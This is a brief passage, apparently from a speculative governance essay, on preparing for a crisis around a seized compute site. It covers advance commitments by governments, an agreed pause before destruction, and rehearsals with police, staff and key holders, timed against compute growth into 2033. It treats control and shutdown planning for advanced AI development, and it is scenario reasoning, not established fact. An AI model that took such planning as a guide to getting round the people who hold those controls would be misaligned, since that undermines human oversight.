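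The parties can improve some of these answers before a crisis. H could announce a small first step that it would clearly be willing to take. The outside governments could publish in advance how they would vote after a seizure, so that breaking their word would embarrass them. Plan A's rivals could agree to pause for a few days before destroying anything, while a few days were still enough, and rehearse the whole sequence with the host's police, the site's staff and the officials holding the keys. If a rehearsal in 2033 took 30 hours, they would know roughly when compute growth would leave them too little time, and could stop adding chips before then.
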